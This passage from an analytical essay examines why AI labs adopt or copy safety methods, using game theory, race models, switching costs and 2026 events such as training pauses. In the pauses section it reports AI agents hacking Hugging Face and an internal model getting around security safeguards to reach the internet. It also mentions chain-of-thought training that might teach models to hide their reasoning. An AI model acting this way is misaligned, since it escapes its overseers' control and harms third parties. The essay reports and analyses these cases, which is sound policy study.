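The early spread of RLHF is also weaker evidence about competitors than it looks. The 2017 paper had authors at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so Google's lab helped to invent the method. One of the OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Amanda Askell, an author of the InstructGPT paper, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by the time it came out. These labs didn't have to trust a stranger's idea or learn an unfamiliar technique from a paper. DeepSeek is a better test because it has no known ties of this kind. It used a model's votes as feedback for V3, which suggests that at least a method closely related to RLHF can reach a lab through publication alone.

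Researchers have since changed the method a good deal. AI feedback, as in constitutional AI, can replace many of the human ratings. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three techniques that aim to do without a separately trained reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the preference formula above into the language model's training, so a developer can train directly on pairs of answers. Identity policy optimisation also uses pairs, but doesn't assume that a hidden reward explains people's choices. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable. All three should make preference training simpler for a lab that has never done it.

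*The case for a negative alignment tax* offers OpenAI's o1 reasoning models as a newer example than RLHF. They were better at multi-step problems and improved fourfold on a test of jailbreak resistance, and the post attributes both gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. This example is weaker than RLHF because the two gains may have had different causes, and because Huang and colleagues found that safety training made several reasoning models worse at reasoning.

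### Whether safety explains the spread

The details of InstructGPT suggest that labs adopted RLHF to make models more useful rather than safer. When a customer asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors producing training data prioritized helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

InstructGPT's safety gains over GPT-3 were uneven. The clearest was in truthfulness, which paying customers want anyway. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. That advantage disappeared without the request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It did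 no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias.

The model trained only on the contractors' example answers was the least toxic on the toxicity test, but the contractors also liked it least, perhaps because its answers were very short or broken. A lab that cared only about toxicity might have stopped there, but OpenAI went on to reinforcement learning and sold the model that people preferred.

Critics of RLHF say that it also sped up commercial AI, by turning a text predictor that needed careful prompting into something ordinary customers would pay for. The InstructGPT results make this plausible, since RLHF improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. How much it sped things up depends on what labs would have used instead. The obvious alternatives were FLAN and T0, two existing collections of training tasks that also taught models to follow instructions, but the contractors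 preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on them 78 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. RLHF therefore probably brought useful chatbots forward, though these comparisons can't show by how long.

A faster race among labs is an externality, so a lab doesn't consider it when deciding whether to adopt a safety method. One reader of the post on negative taxes argued that, in the long run, alignment research can make AI more useful on average even if a safe version of some very powerful future system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. RLHF's commercial success is evidence only that alignment research can make AI more useful.

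### Harms that customers notice

A lab gains commercially from preventing a harm when customers notice the harm and blame the product. An agent that deletes the wrong files costs the customer money the same day. A chatbot that leaks a client's data or threatens a user embarrasses both the business that installed it and the lab that made it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot embarrassed the company when its alter ego, "Sydney", threatened people.

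Other harms fall mainly on people who aren't the lab's customers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are members of the public. If future systems seek power against their developers' wishes, the damage could come years after the lab sold the earlier models they were developed from. A lab would suffer from either disaster, but its loss would be tiny compared with everyone else's.

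In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined whether the labs' research followed such incentives. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, then assessed how each type would affect a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

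| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentive, as Delaney and colleagues see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Makes models much more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of how to build models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in high-stakes work, such as surgery or driving |
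| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfy regulators and support claims that a model is safe |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Reducing them might make a model less valuable |

Delaney and colleagues found the most papers in the area with the most obvious commercial value. Even there, they expected labs to concentrate on ready-to-use techniques such as RLHF over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge. By contrast, work against power-seeking could make a product worse by suppressing tendencies it needs. A model that manages a supply chain has to plan and pursue goals persistently, which are the same tendencies that worry safety researchers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, and did not expect companies to become much more interested in it.

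Interpretability fits this explanation less well. Its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it had 19 papers, most of them from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than any general incentive. The count also omits unpublished work, and labs have reasons to keep their most commercially useful research private, so research could favor commercially useful methods more than the table shows. The count ends before OpenAI released o1, and the balance of research may have changed since.

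### Who pays for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models some of these incentives mathematically. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. This saves the agencies money but causes occasional accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then faces fines or damage to its reputation, but the provider bears none of these losses directly.

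The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, n, and negotiates an access fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety data of its own to add, k, and the agencies compete for sales. Leaving out the fee, an agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that training can remove, and β measures how quickly more data removes them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits an agency's work less well than the agency's own.

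An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and also takes sales from its rivals. The agencies as a group gain from the lower costs but gain nothing when a sale moves from one of them to another. As a result, each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. If there are m agencies and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency values a cut in its costs more than the whole industry does by a factor of

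(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1 and the provider collects little data, each agency's model has about 1.5 times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. This is still slightly less than the amount that would maximise the combined gains of the companies and their consumers.

The provider gains from safety only through its fees. A safer model is worth more to an agency, and the provider negotiates a share φ of that extra value. If the agencies pay by subscription and still add some data of their own, the provider chooses φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the level of n that would maximize the industry's profit. That is a quarter if φ and ρ are both 0.5. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee.

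According to Tsoy, moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would not change investment, because the provider would raise its fees to match. Adding new liability could increase investment, but mainly where more training can prevent accidents.

An AI lab that sells access to its models is like the provider in Tsoy's model. A rival's published safety method makes safety cheaper to produce. In the example above, halving the provider's cost per unit of data would quadruple the amount of data it chooses, as long as the agencies were still adding their own. Labs therefore have a reason, under this model, to adopt each other's methods even when they bear none of the accident costs. Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, but an informal extension suggests that competition among several would lower fees without changing investment, provided that clients found it hard to switch.

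All of this concerns accidents that an agency pays for. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training. A travel agency has little reason to pay a higher fee for protection against a disaster whose victims are mostly not its customers. A provider that earns more by preventing bad legal advice would therefore probably earn little extra by preventing a biological attack.

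### When every lab has the same advantage

Labs compete with each other much as the travel agencies do. In the demand model from the previous section, with σ = 1, labs A and B have equally good models and each has half the sales. If lab A adopts a safety method that makes its model one point better, its share rises to 73 per cent. If lab B then copies the method, both return to 50 per cent. A no longer gains any sales from the method, but it can't drop it without its share falling to 27 per cent.

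If the method costs each of two labs $40 million a year, both are $40 million a year worse off than before either adopted it, unless the better models attract new customers or sell at higher prices. RLHF probably did attract new customers, so labs as a group may have gained from it. But a lab would have had to copy RLHF even if the group hadn't gained.

The first lab to use a safety method that also improves its product makes most of the extra profit before its rivals catch up. With RLHF this period may have been short, since Anthropic published its own results within a year of InstructGPT's release, though some of its staff already knew the method. A lab that expects rivals to copy such a method quickly has less to gain from developing another one and more reason to keep the details secret.

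Commercial pressure protects only the parts of a safety method that customers notice. A lab would lose business at once if it stopped training its models to follow instructions, but it might lose very little if it kept that training and told its raters to worry less about harm to third parties. It could even gain customers who were tired of refusals.

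## How competition changes the decision to adopt

How many sales a lab loses by using a safety method depends on whether its rivals use it too. A lab whose filter slows every answer loses few customers if every other chatbot has the same filter. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how two labs can each turn down a method even though both would be better off if both used it.

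### A game with two labs

Labs A and B each decide whether to adopt a costly safety method, without knowing what the other will do. To keep the arithmetic short, set three terms of the accounting condition to zero: the reputational gain r, the switching cost s and the legal cost l. The other figures are invented, in millions of dollars. An adopter gains g = 60 and pays an alignment tax of t = 100. If its rival doesn't adopt, the adopter also loses business worth d = 150, which goes to the rival. Each lab gains e = 80 when the other adopts, perhaps because a serious accident at either lab would bring stricter regulation for both. (In this game e covers only the effect on the other lab, and leaves out the sales that lab picks up.)

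| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adopts | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −190, B gets 230 |
| A does not adopt | A gets 230, B gets −190 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both labs adopt, each gets 60 − 100 + 80 = 40. A lab that adopts alone gets 60 − 100 − 150 = −190, and its rival gets 80 + 150 = 230.

If A expects B to adopt, A can get 40 by adopting too or 230 by refusing. If A expects B to refuse, A can get −190 by adopting or 0 by refusing. Refusing is better by 190 in both cases. B faces the same choice, so neither adopts and both get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

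Whatever its rival does, adopting changes a lab's own payoff by g − t − d. So adoption pays only when

g > t + d

but both labs do better by adopting together than by both refusing when

g + e > t

With these figures, 60 is far less than 250, while 140 is more than 100. The first condition omits the benefit e because a lab's own choice doesn't affect it. If one company owned both labs, it would adopt the method in both, since d would only move money from one of its labs to the other.

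Now suppose the method is less burdensome, with t = 20 and d = 30. If both labs adopt, each gets 120. A lab that adopts alone gets 10, and its rival gets 110. Adopting is now better by 10 whatever the other lab does, so both adopt without any agreement. The computing overhead of Constitutional Classifiers fell in a similar way, from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, but outsiders can't tell whether that was enough to change a rival's decision.

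This example uses the first set of costs, but each lab gains a further k = 220 when both adopt. (This k is unrelated to the bias factor in the accounting condition.) The gain might come from hospitals and governments that won't buy AI until the whole industry meets some standard. For an agreed slowdown, it might come from lower spending. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down would suit the labs because each new model costs so much more than the last, according to a Chinese-language UA.News report, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

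With k included, each lab gets 260 if both adopt. That beats the 230 a lab would get by refusing while its rival adopts. Adopting alone still brings −190, so each lab wants to adopt only if the other does. If p is the probability that the rival will adopt, adopting is the better bet when

p > (t + d − g) / k

which here is 190/220, or about 0.86. A lab that was 80 per cent sure of its rival would still refuse. In a game like this, a believable promise from a rival can change a lab's decision. In the original game it can't, because a lab that trusts the promise does even better by breaking ranks.

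Labs also make this kind of decision again with every new model. Suppose they play the original game repeatedly, and each will stop adopting for good once the other does. A lab that stops adopting gets 230 once and nothing afterwards, while a lab that keeps adopting gets 40 every round. If each round is worth δ times the one before it, adopting is the better choice when 40/(1 − δ) is more than 230, or when δ is above about 0.83. A lab that expects the next model to decide the whole contest will put δ much lower. The threat to stop adopting also fails if neither lab can see what the other is doing.

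### Models of a race

In the two-lab game, a lab either adopts a method or doesn't, but a lab in a race can also choose how much safety to give up for speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early mathematical model of an AI race.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

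When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

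In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, extra teams can increase the danger because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The researchers were surprised to find that the danger also increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to take fewer safety precautions.

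Later work has complicated the finding about information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public reduces the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. Labs deciding what to tell each other would therefore need to know how close their race is to that extreme, and it isn't obvious how they could find out.

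Jensen and colleagues' own model has labs buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. With some symbols changed to avoid confusion with the accounting condition, a lab that uses x units on safety and y on performance gets

P = B y^β

S = A x^α / P^θ

P is the lab's performance. S is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so S = 9 means a probability of nine in ten. A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing power helps. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A high θ means a large alignment tax, which this paper calls the safety tax.

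Each lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and harms everyone. If the prize is worth 1, a lab tries to maximise

σq − (1 − σ)D − c(x + y)

where σ is the probability that no lab causes a disaster, D is what a disaster costs the lab, and c is the price of computing power. The researchers couldn't find a general formula for the labs' best choices, so they calculated them numerically.

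They first considered identical labs, for which more expensive computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Doubling a lab's x and y multiplies S by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2, S falls by 29 per cent, so labs that can afford less of both are safer. If θ is 0.5, S rises by 19 per cent, so more expensive computing power makes a disaster more likely.

A large enough subsidy to a single lab can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may increase the risk by intensifying the race. When θ is high, it is often better to subsidise the more productive lab, because helping the less productive one narrows the gap between them and encourages both to cut corners. A subsidy usually reduces the risk if the lab receiving it believes safety is much harder to achieve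 than its rivals do, but often increases the risk if that lab is only somewhat more cautious.

Unlike a subsidy, a published safety method raises A for any lab that uses it. The model's equations imply that the lab would then use less computing power for safety, which would offset part of the improvement. If α is 0.5 and a disaster is already unlikely, doubling A leads a lab to cut that computing power by about 37 per cent, so the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 59 per cent instead of doubling. If a rival adopts a method, the gain in safety may therefore be smaller than the originator would expect from its tests.

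Both race models suggest that a lab with a large lead has more room to be careful, but they are too simple to show how large the lead must be. In each model, every lab chooses once, at the same time as the others, and in Jensen and colleagues' version no lab can enter or leave the race. Real labs can watch one another, hire one another's staff and change their approach during the race.

### Five conditions for cooperation

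Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, describe careful development as a collective action problem. Many companies would prefer the whole industry to take fewer risks, but competition gives each company a reason to move faster. The paper identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table matches each factor to the two-lab game, using the original payoffs from before the bonus for joint adoption:

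| Factor | Meaning | In the two-lab game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | Each lab expects the other to cooperate | The labs' confidence in each other, p |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot by cooperating | Each gets 40 |
| Low exposure | A lab that cooperates alone loses little | It loses 190 |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little by exploiting the other's cooperation | It gets 230 instead of 40 |
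| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | Each gets 0, so they lose nothing |

Changing one factor can change the kind of game the labs are playing. Suppose each lab would lose 250 in a disaster if neither adopted, and one adopter would be enough to prevent it. A lab would now adopt if it expected its rival to refuse, since losing 190 is better than losing 250, but it would still refuse if it expected its rival to adopt. Each lab would therefore try to convince the other that it would never adopt.

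A small loss from adopting alone matters most when both labs want to cooperate but don't trust each other enough. In the version with k = 220, each lab had to be 86 per cent sure its rival would adopt too. If the loss fell from 190 to 50, 63 per cent would be enough. A lab could reduce the loss by testing a method on one product first, or by keeping the right to drop it.

Askell and colleagues suggest that labs and others correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of the work to oversight, and reward companies that meet higher standards. Publishing a safety method is perhaps the easiest way to collaborate on research, because a lab can do it without knowing whether others will reciprocate.

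Askell and colleagues also question how strong the competitive pressure is. The first company to develop a technology can win customers who find it hard to leave and secure scarce staff or hardware. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and may face clearer regulation. Some economists think the later entrant often has the better position. If that is true of AI, d is small and a lab loses little by being slower. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount and companies care only about profit. They don't believe companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies as if they did could make it true.

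### Whether a costly method favours reckless labs

Some people who favour regulation argue that safety research can backfire without it. The argument has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
2. Labs that follow stricter safety standards improve their AI more slowly, because testing takes time and a failed test may mean retraining the model.
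3. Reckless labs are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful labs adopt more of the safety methods that researchers publish than reckless labs do.

If all four are true, each new method that slows development puts the careful labs further behind the reckless ones. The leading lab could end up more reckless than if nobody had published the method.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the method. RLHF made models more useful, so a lab that ignored it would have fallen behind. Even a method that slows a lab down may not change who leads. Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months and that a method slows a careful lab by 5 per cent. After two years, a reckless rival that started level would be 23 per cent more capable, but the careful lab would be only about five weeks behind, and random delays or lucky discoveries could easily matter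 more than that.

The first premise has some theoretical support, but the leading labs have so far stayed close in capability despite their differences over safety. This could change if AI begins to do most of the work of developing its successors, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

Even if all the premises hold, publishing a method could still reduce the overall risk, because the method makes the careful lab safer. Suppose only the leading lab can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 20 per cent if the reckless lab leads and 10 per cent if the careful lab leads, and the careful lab has a 60 per cent chance of leading. The total risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per cent. If the careful lab then adopts a method that halves its own risk to 5 per cent but slows it down, the total risk falls as long as it still has more than a 40 per cent chance of leading. These figures are invented,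 but they show that the argument holds only if the method considerably reduces the careful lab's chance of leading in return for a fairly small gain in safety.

Anthropic argues that a careful lab should stay near the front and draw its rivals towards better practices, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that the strategy encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best lab's standards are too low. The strategy's value depends partly on how much rivals copy the leading lab's safety practices, which is easier to observe than how much they speed up.

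### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs' safety policies reflect a fear of adopting safeguards that competitors don't. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

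The clause limits OpenAI's commercial risk, since it can drop a safeguard that is losing it business. It may also discourage rivals from cutting corners, because a rival that releases an unprotected system can't count on keeping the customers it gains. But one reckless release could lead several careful labs to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. Because it promised to announce adjustments publicly, its silence is better evidence that it hasn't made any than a lab's silence usually is.

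Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy specified the protections required at each level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with the looser one described above, which takes competitors into account.

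Anthropic's explanation is close to the argument about reckless labs. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as writing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

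Both companies moved towards promises that would put them at less of a disadvantage if their rivals didn't cooperate, as the two-lab game predicts. Neither had to copy the other, since both faced the same incentive. But a lab can still act cautiously after weakening its promise. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after giving up its firm commitment to pause. A lab may find it easier to accept a delay whose length it controls than to promise in advance to stop for as long as necessary.

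### The pauses of 2026

Several of the year's pauses followed accidents. Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had described a two-week pause in training after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By early September Anthropic had also announced temporary slowdowns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

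Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused again later that month, this time because an internal model had got around security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

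OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure, so we have only the company's word for it. The cost is plausible, because customers wait for new models and rivals were still training theirs. But the pause doesn't show that OpenAI was willing to lose money for the public's benefit. The accident had raised g in the game, because a lab whose model has just escaped its controls has strong private reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the chance of a worse escape.

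OpenAI also complains that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which is the uncertainty that p represents. It wants shared standards, partly so that careful labs aren't put at a competitive disadvantage. It has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes this can help define the capability levels at which stricter safeguards would apply. According to UA.News, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that labs calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

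### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because the company says no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic decided it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company therefore put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

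If a US rival is three months behind Anthropic, a six-week delay would use up almost half of the lead. For a Chinese lab 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead. The true loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued with smaller research projects. According to UA.News, Amodei says in a footnote that these projects will make up some of the lost time but far from all of it. He also says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

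Besides delaying its model, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of this work clearly benefits Anthropic itself. The weights of a frontier model are among a lab's most valuable possessions, and a rival that stole them could save years of research. So part of what looks like a sacrifice for everyone's safety may be Anthropic protecting its own property.

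Outsiders can't easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Its strongest evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, which already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

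Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, which might suggest that investors didn't consider the delay expensive. But the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

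This rule probably slows a lab much less than the six-week delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the work done in 14 days with the old model would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the lab loses 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the lab would lose seven days. The rule therefore has little effect on a lab's progress now, but the effect grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a lab would be most tempted to drop the rule.

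### Whether rivals followed

No rival appears to have matched the six-week delay or the 14-day wait. On 1 December, the day after Amodei's announcement, Gangwar (2026) was still asking in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any other company would slow down. Because so little time had passed, this is weak evidence that rivals had decided against it. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing principles for the industry, but it announced no new delay or waiting period of its own.

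OpenAI's September pause came before Anthropic's delay and had a different cause, so it wasn't a response, but it may have made the delay easier. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than it would have to a rival moving at full speed. The two labs could have slowed down together without either agreeing to match the other.

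Public support has been easier to get than matching action. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea of pacing AI development after Amodei's first essay in September. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which would take up far less of a lab's time than a delay in training. Jensen Huang disagreed with slowing down, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that labs use and would get fewer orders if labs built fewer new models.

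Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab in the United States wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. If the new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, the wait would set each lab's research back 10 to 15 days. Since its American rivals would lose the same time, a lab would have much less reason to fear losing business to them. A law would also avoid doubts about whether competitors can legally agree among themselves to slow down.

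However, a US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

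## Switching costs in an established training pipeline

A lab that adopts a new safety method has to fit it into a training process that already works, even if the lab expects to lose no business to its rivals. Economists first studied such switching costs as a problem for buyers. Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s how customers who have learned to use one supplier's product may stay with it when a rival sells an equally good one for less. In a 2007 survey, Joseph Farrell and Klemperer wrote that a product has switching costs when people buy it repeatedly and find it costly to change sellers. Buyers may have to learn a new system, replace equipment that fits the old one, or risk a product they haven't tried.

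A lab switching to a competitor's safety method would be like a customer changing suppliers, except that the lab would be replacing its own work. Its data, code and tests all fit the method it uses now.

The alignment tax, t, recurs for as long as a lab uses a method, as when a filter uses computing power each time it runs. The lab incurs the switching cost, s, only once, when it installs the method, so it can spread s over several models. The switching cost also depends on the lab's history. A new lab has no existing process to replace, so it might adopt a method that an established competitor with an equally good model would turn down.

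### What a lab has to redo

Adopting a competitor's method usually starts with data. A lab may need to generate its own safety examples, since training on a rival's can harm its model's reasoning more than training on its own. If the method changes which answers count as good, the lab also needs new ratings and a new reward model, because the old one will keep rewarding the old answers.

Changes to training code are risky because mistakes can be hard to notice. Labs generally try not to reward or penalise a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so might teach the model to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.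 The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists further problems from the company's August 2026 report, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. There is no sign that a rival's method caused any of these errors. But a lab that can make such mistakes in its own process and miss them for several releases has good reason to check any code change carefully, and that checking is part of s.

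A new method can also clash with earlier stages of training. Inoculation prompting works best when the added instruction actually makes the model misbehave. Riché, Tan and colleagues found in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that their prompts often failed to do this in experiments on harmful advice, perhaps because the models had already learned to refuse harmful requests. One of the prompts that worked better told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". A lab whose models refuse more firmly might have to look harder for a prompt that works, or apply the method earlier in training.

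Once the lab changes a model's training, its old test results no longer describe the model. Anthropic (2026) reported tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in areas including chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, high-stakes misalignment and cybersecurity. The company's risk report on Mythos Preview runs to about 60 pages and describes how it checks its training tasks and data, so changing those checks would mean rewriting parts of the next report. METR counted 12 developers with published frontier safety policies, and a new method may have to fit the commitments in those policies. Retesting can also delay the release if the lab adds the method late.

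### When the change pays for itself

Let b be what a method gains the lab each year after the alignment tax and other running costs, and let T be the number of years the lab uses it. Ignoring interest, the change pays when

bT > s

A hypothetical method costs a lab $50 million to install and then gains it $30 million a year, so the lab breaks even after 20 months. The lab loses $20 million if it replaces the method after one year, but comes out $40 million ahead if it keeps the method for three.

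If the lab discounts future gains by 20 per cent a year and counts each year's gain at the end of that year, the three-year profit falls from $40 million to about $13 million. A lab that expects to rebuild its training process every year would reject the method at any discount rate.

The same method can cost much less to adopt at a different time. Suppose the $50 million consists of $15 million for new data and code, $15 million for repeating post-training and evaluations, and $20 million in sales lost because the release is late. If the lab includes the method in its plans for the next model from the start, it would be training and testing that model anyway, and it may avoid the delay. If so, the switching cost falls to $15 million, which the lab earns back from the method in six months.

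A lab can adopt a competitor's method most easily between model generations, but it changes many other things at the same time. If the new model behaves better, its developers may not know whether the method caused the improvement unless they also train a version without it, perhaps at a smaller size.

### When it makes sense to wait

A lab may also reject a good method because it expects a better one. Suppose the lab will switch to the successor as soon as it appears, and installing the successor will cost the same whether or not the lab adopted the first method. Adopting the first method then costs s and gains b per year until the successor arrives. With the original figures, the lab should skip the first method if the successor is less than 20 months away. If the successor is two years away, adopting the first method leaves the lab $10 million better off.

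A lab can benefit from waiting to adopt a method. Anthropic, for example, greatly reduced the compute needed to run Constitutional Classifiers between 2025 and 2026. But a lab can't know in advance that a method will improve so much, and it could use the prospect of something better to put off every method indefinitely. The case for waiting also leaves out the people the method would have protected in the meantime.

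A lab has the least reason to wait for a better method when the current one is cheap to install. If installation costs $500,000 and the method is worth $1 million a year to the lab, the lab should skip it only if a replacement is less than six months away.

### Inoculation prompting: the low-cost case

Inoculation prompting should be among the easiest training methods to adopt, because the lab changes only its training prompts, not the example answers. Adding a 25-token instruction to each of a million examples would add 25 million tokens, less than two parts in a million of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

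*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why the method might work. For a training answer y to a prompt x, it defines

A = log p(y | x, with the instruction) − log p(y | x, without it)

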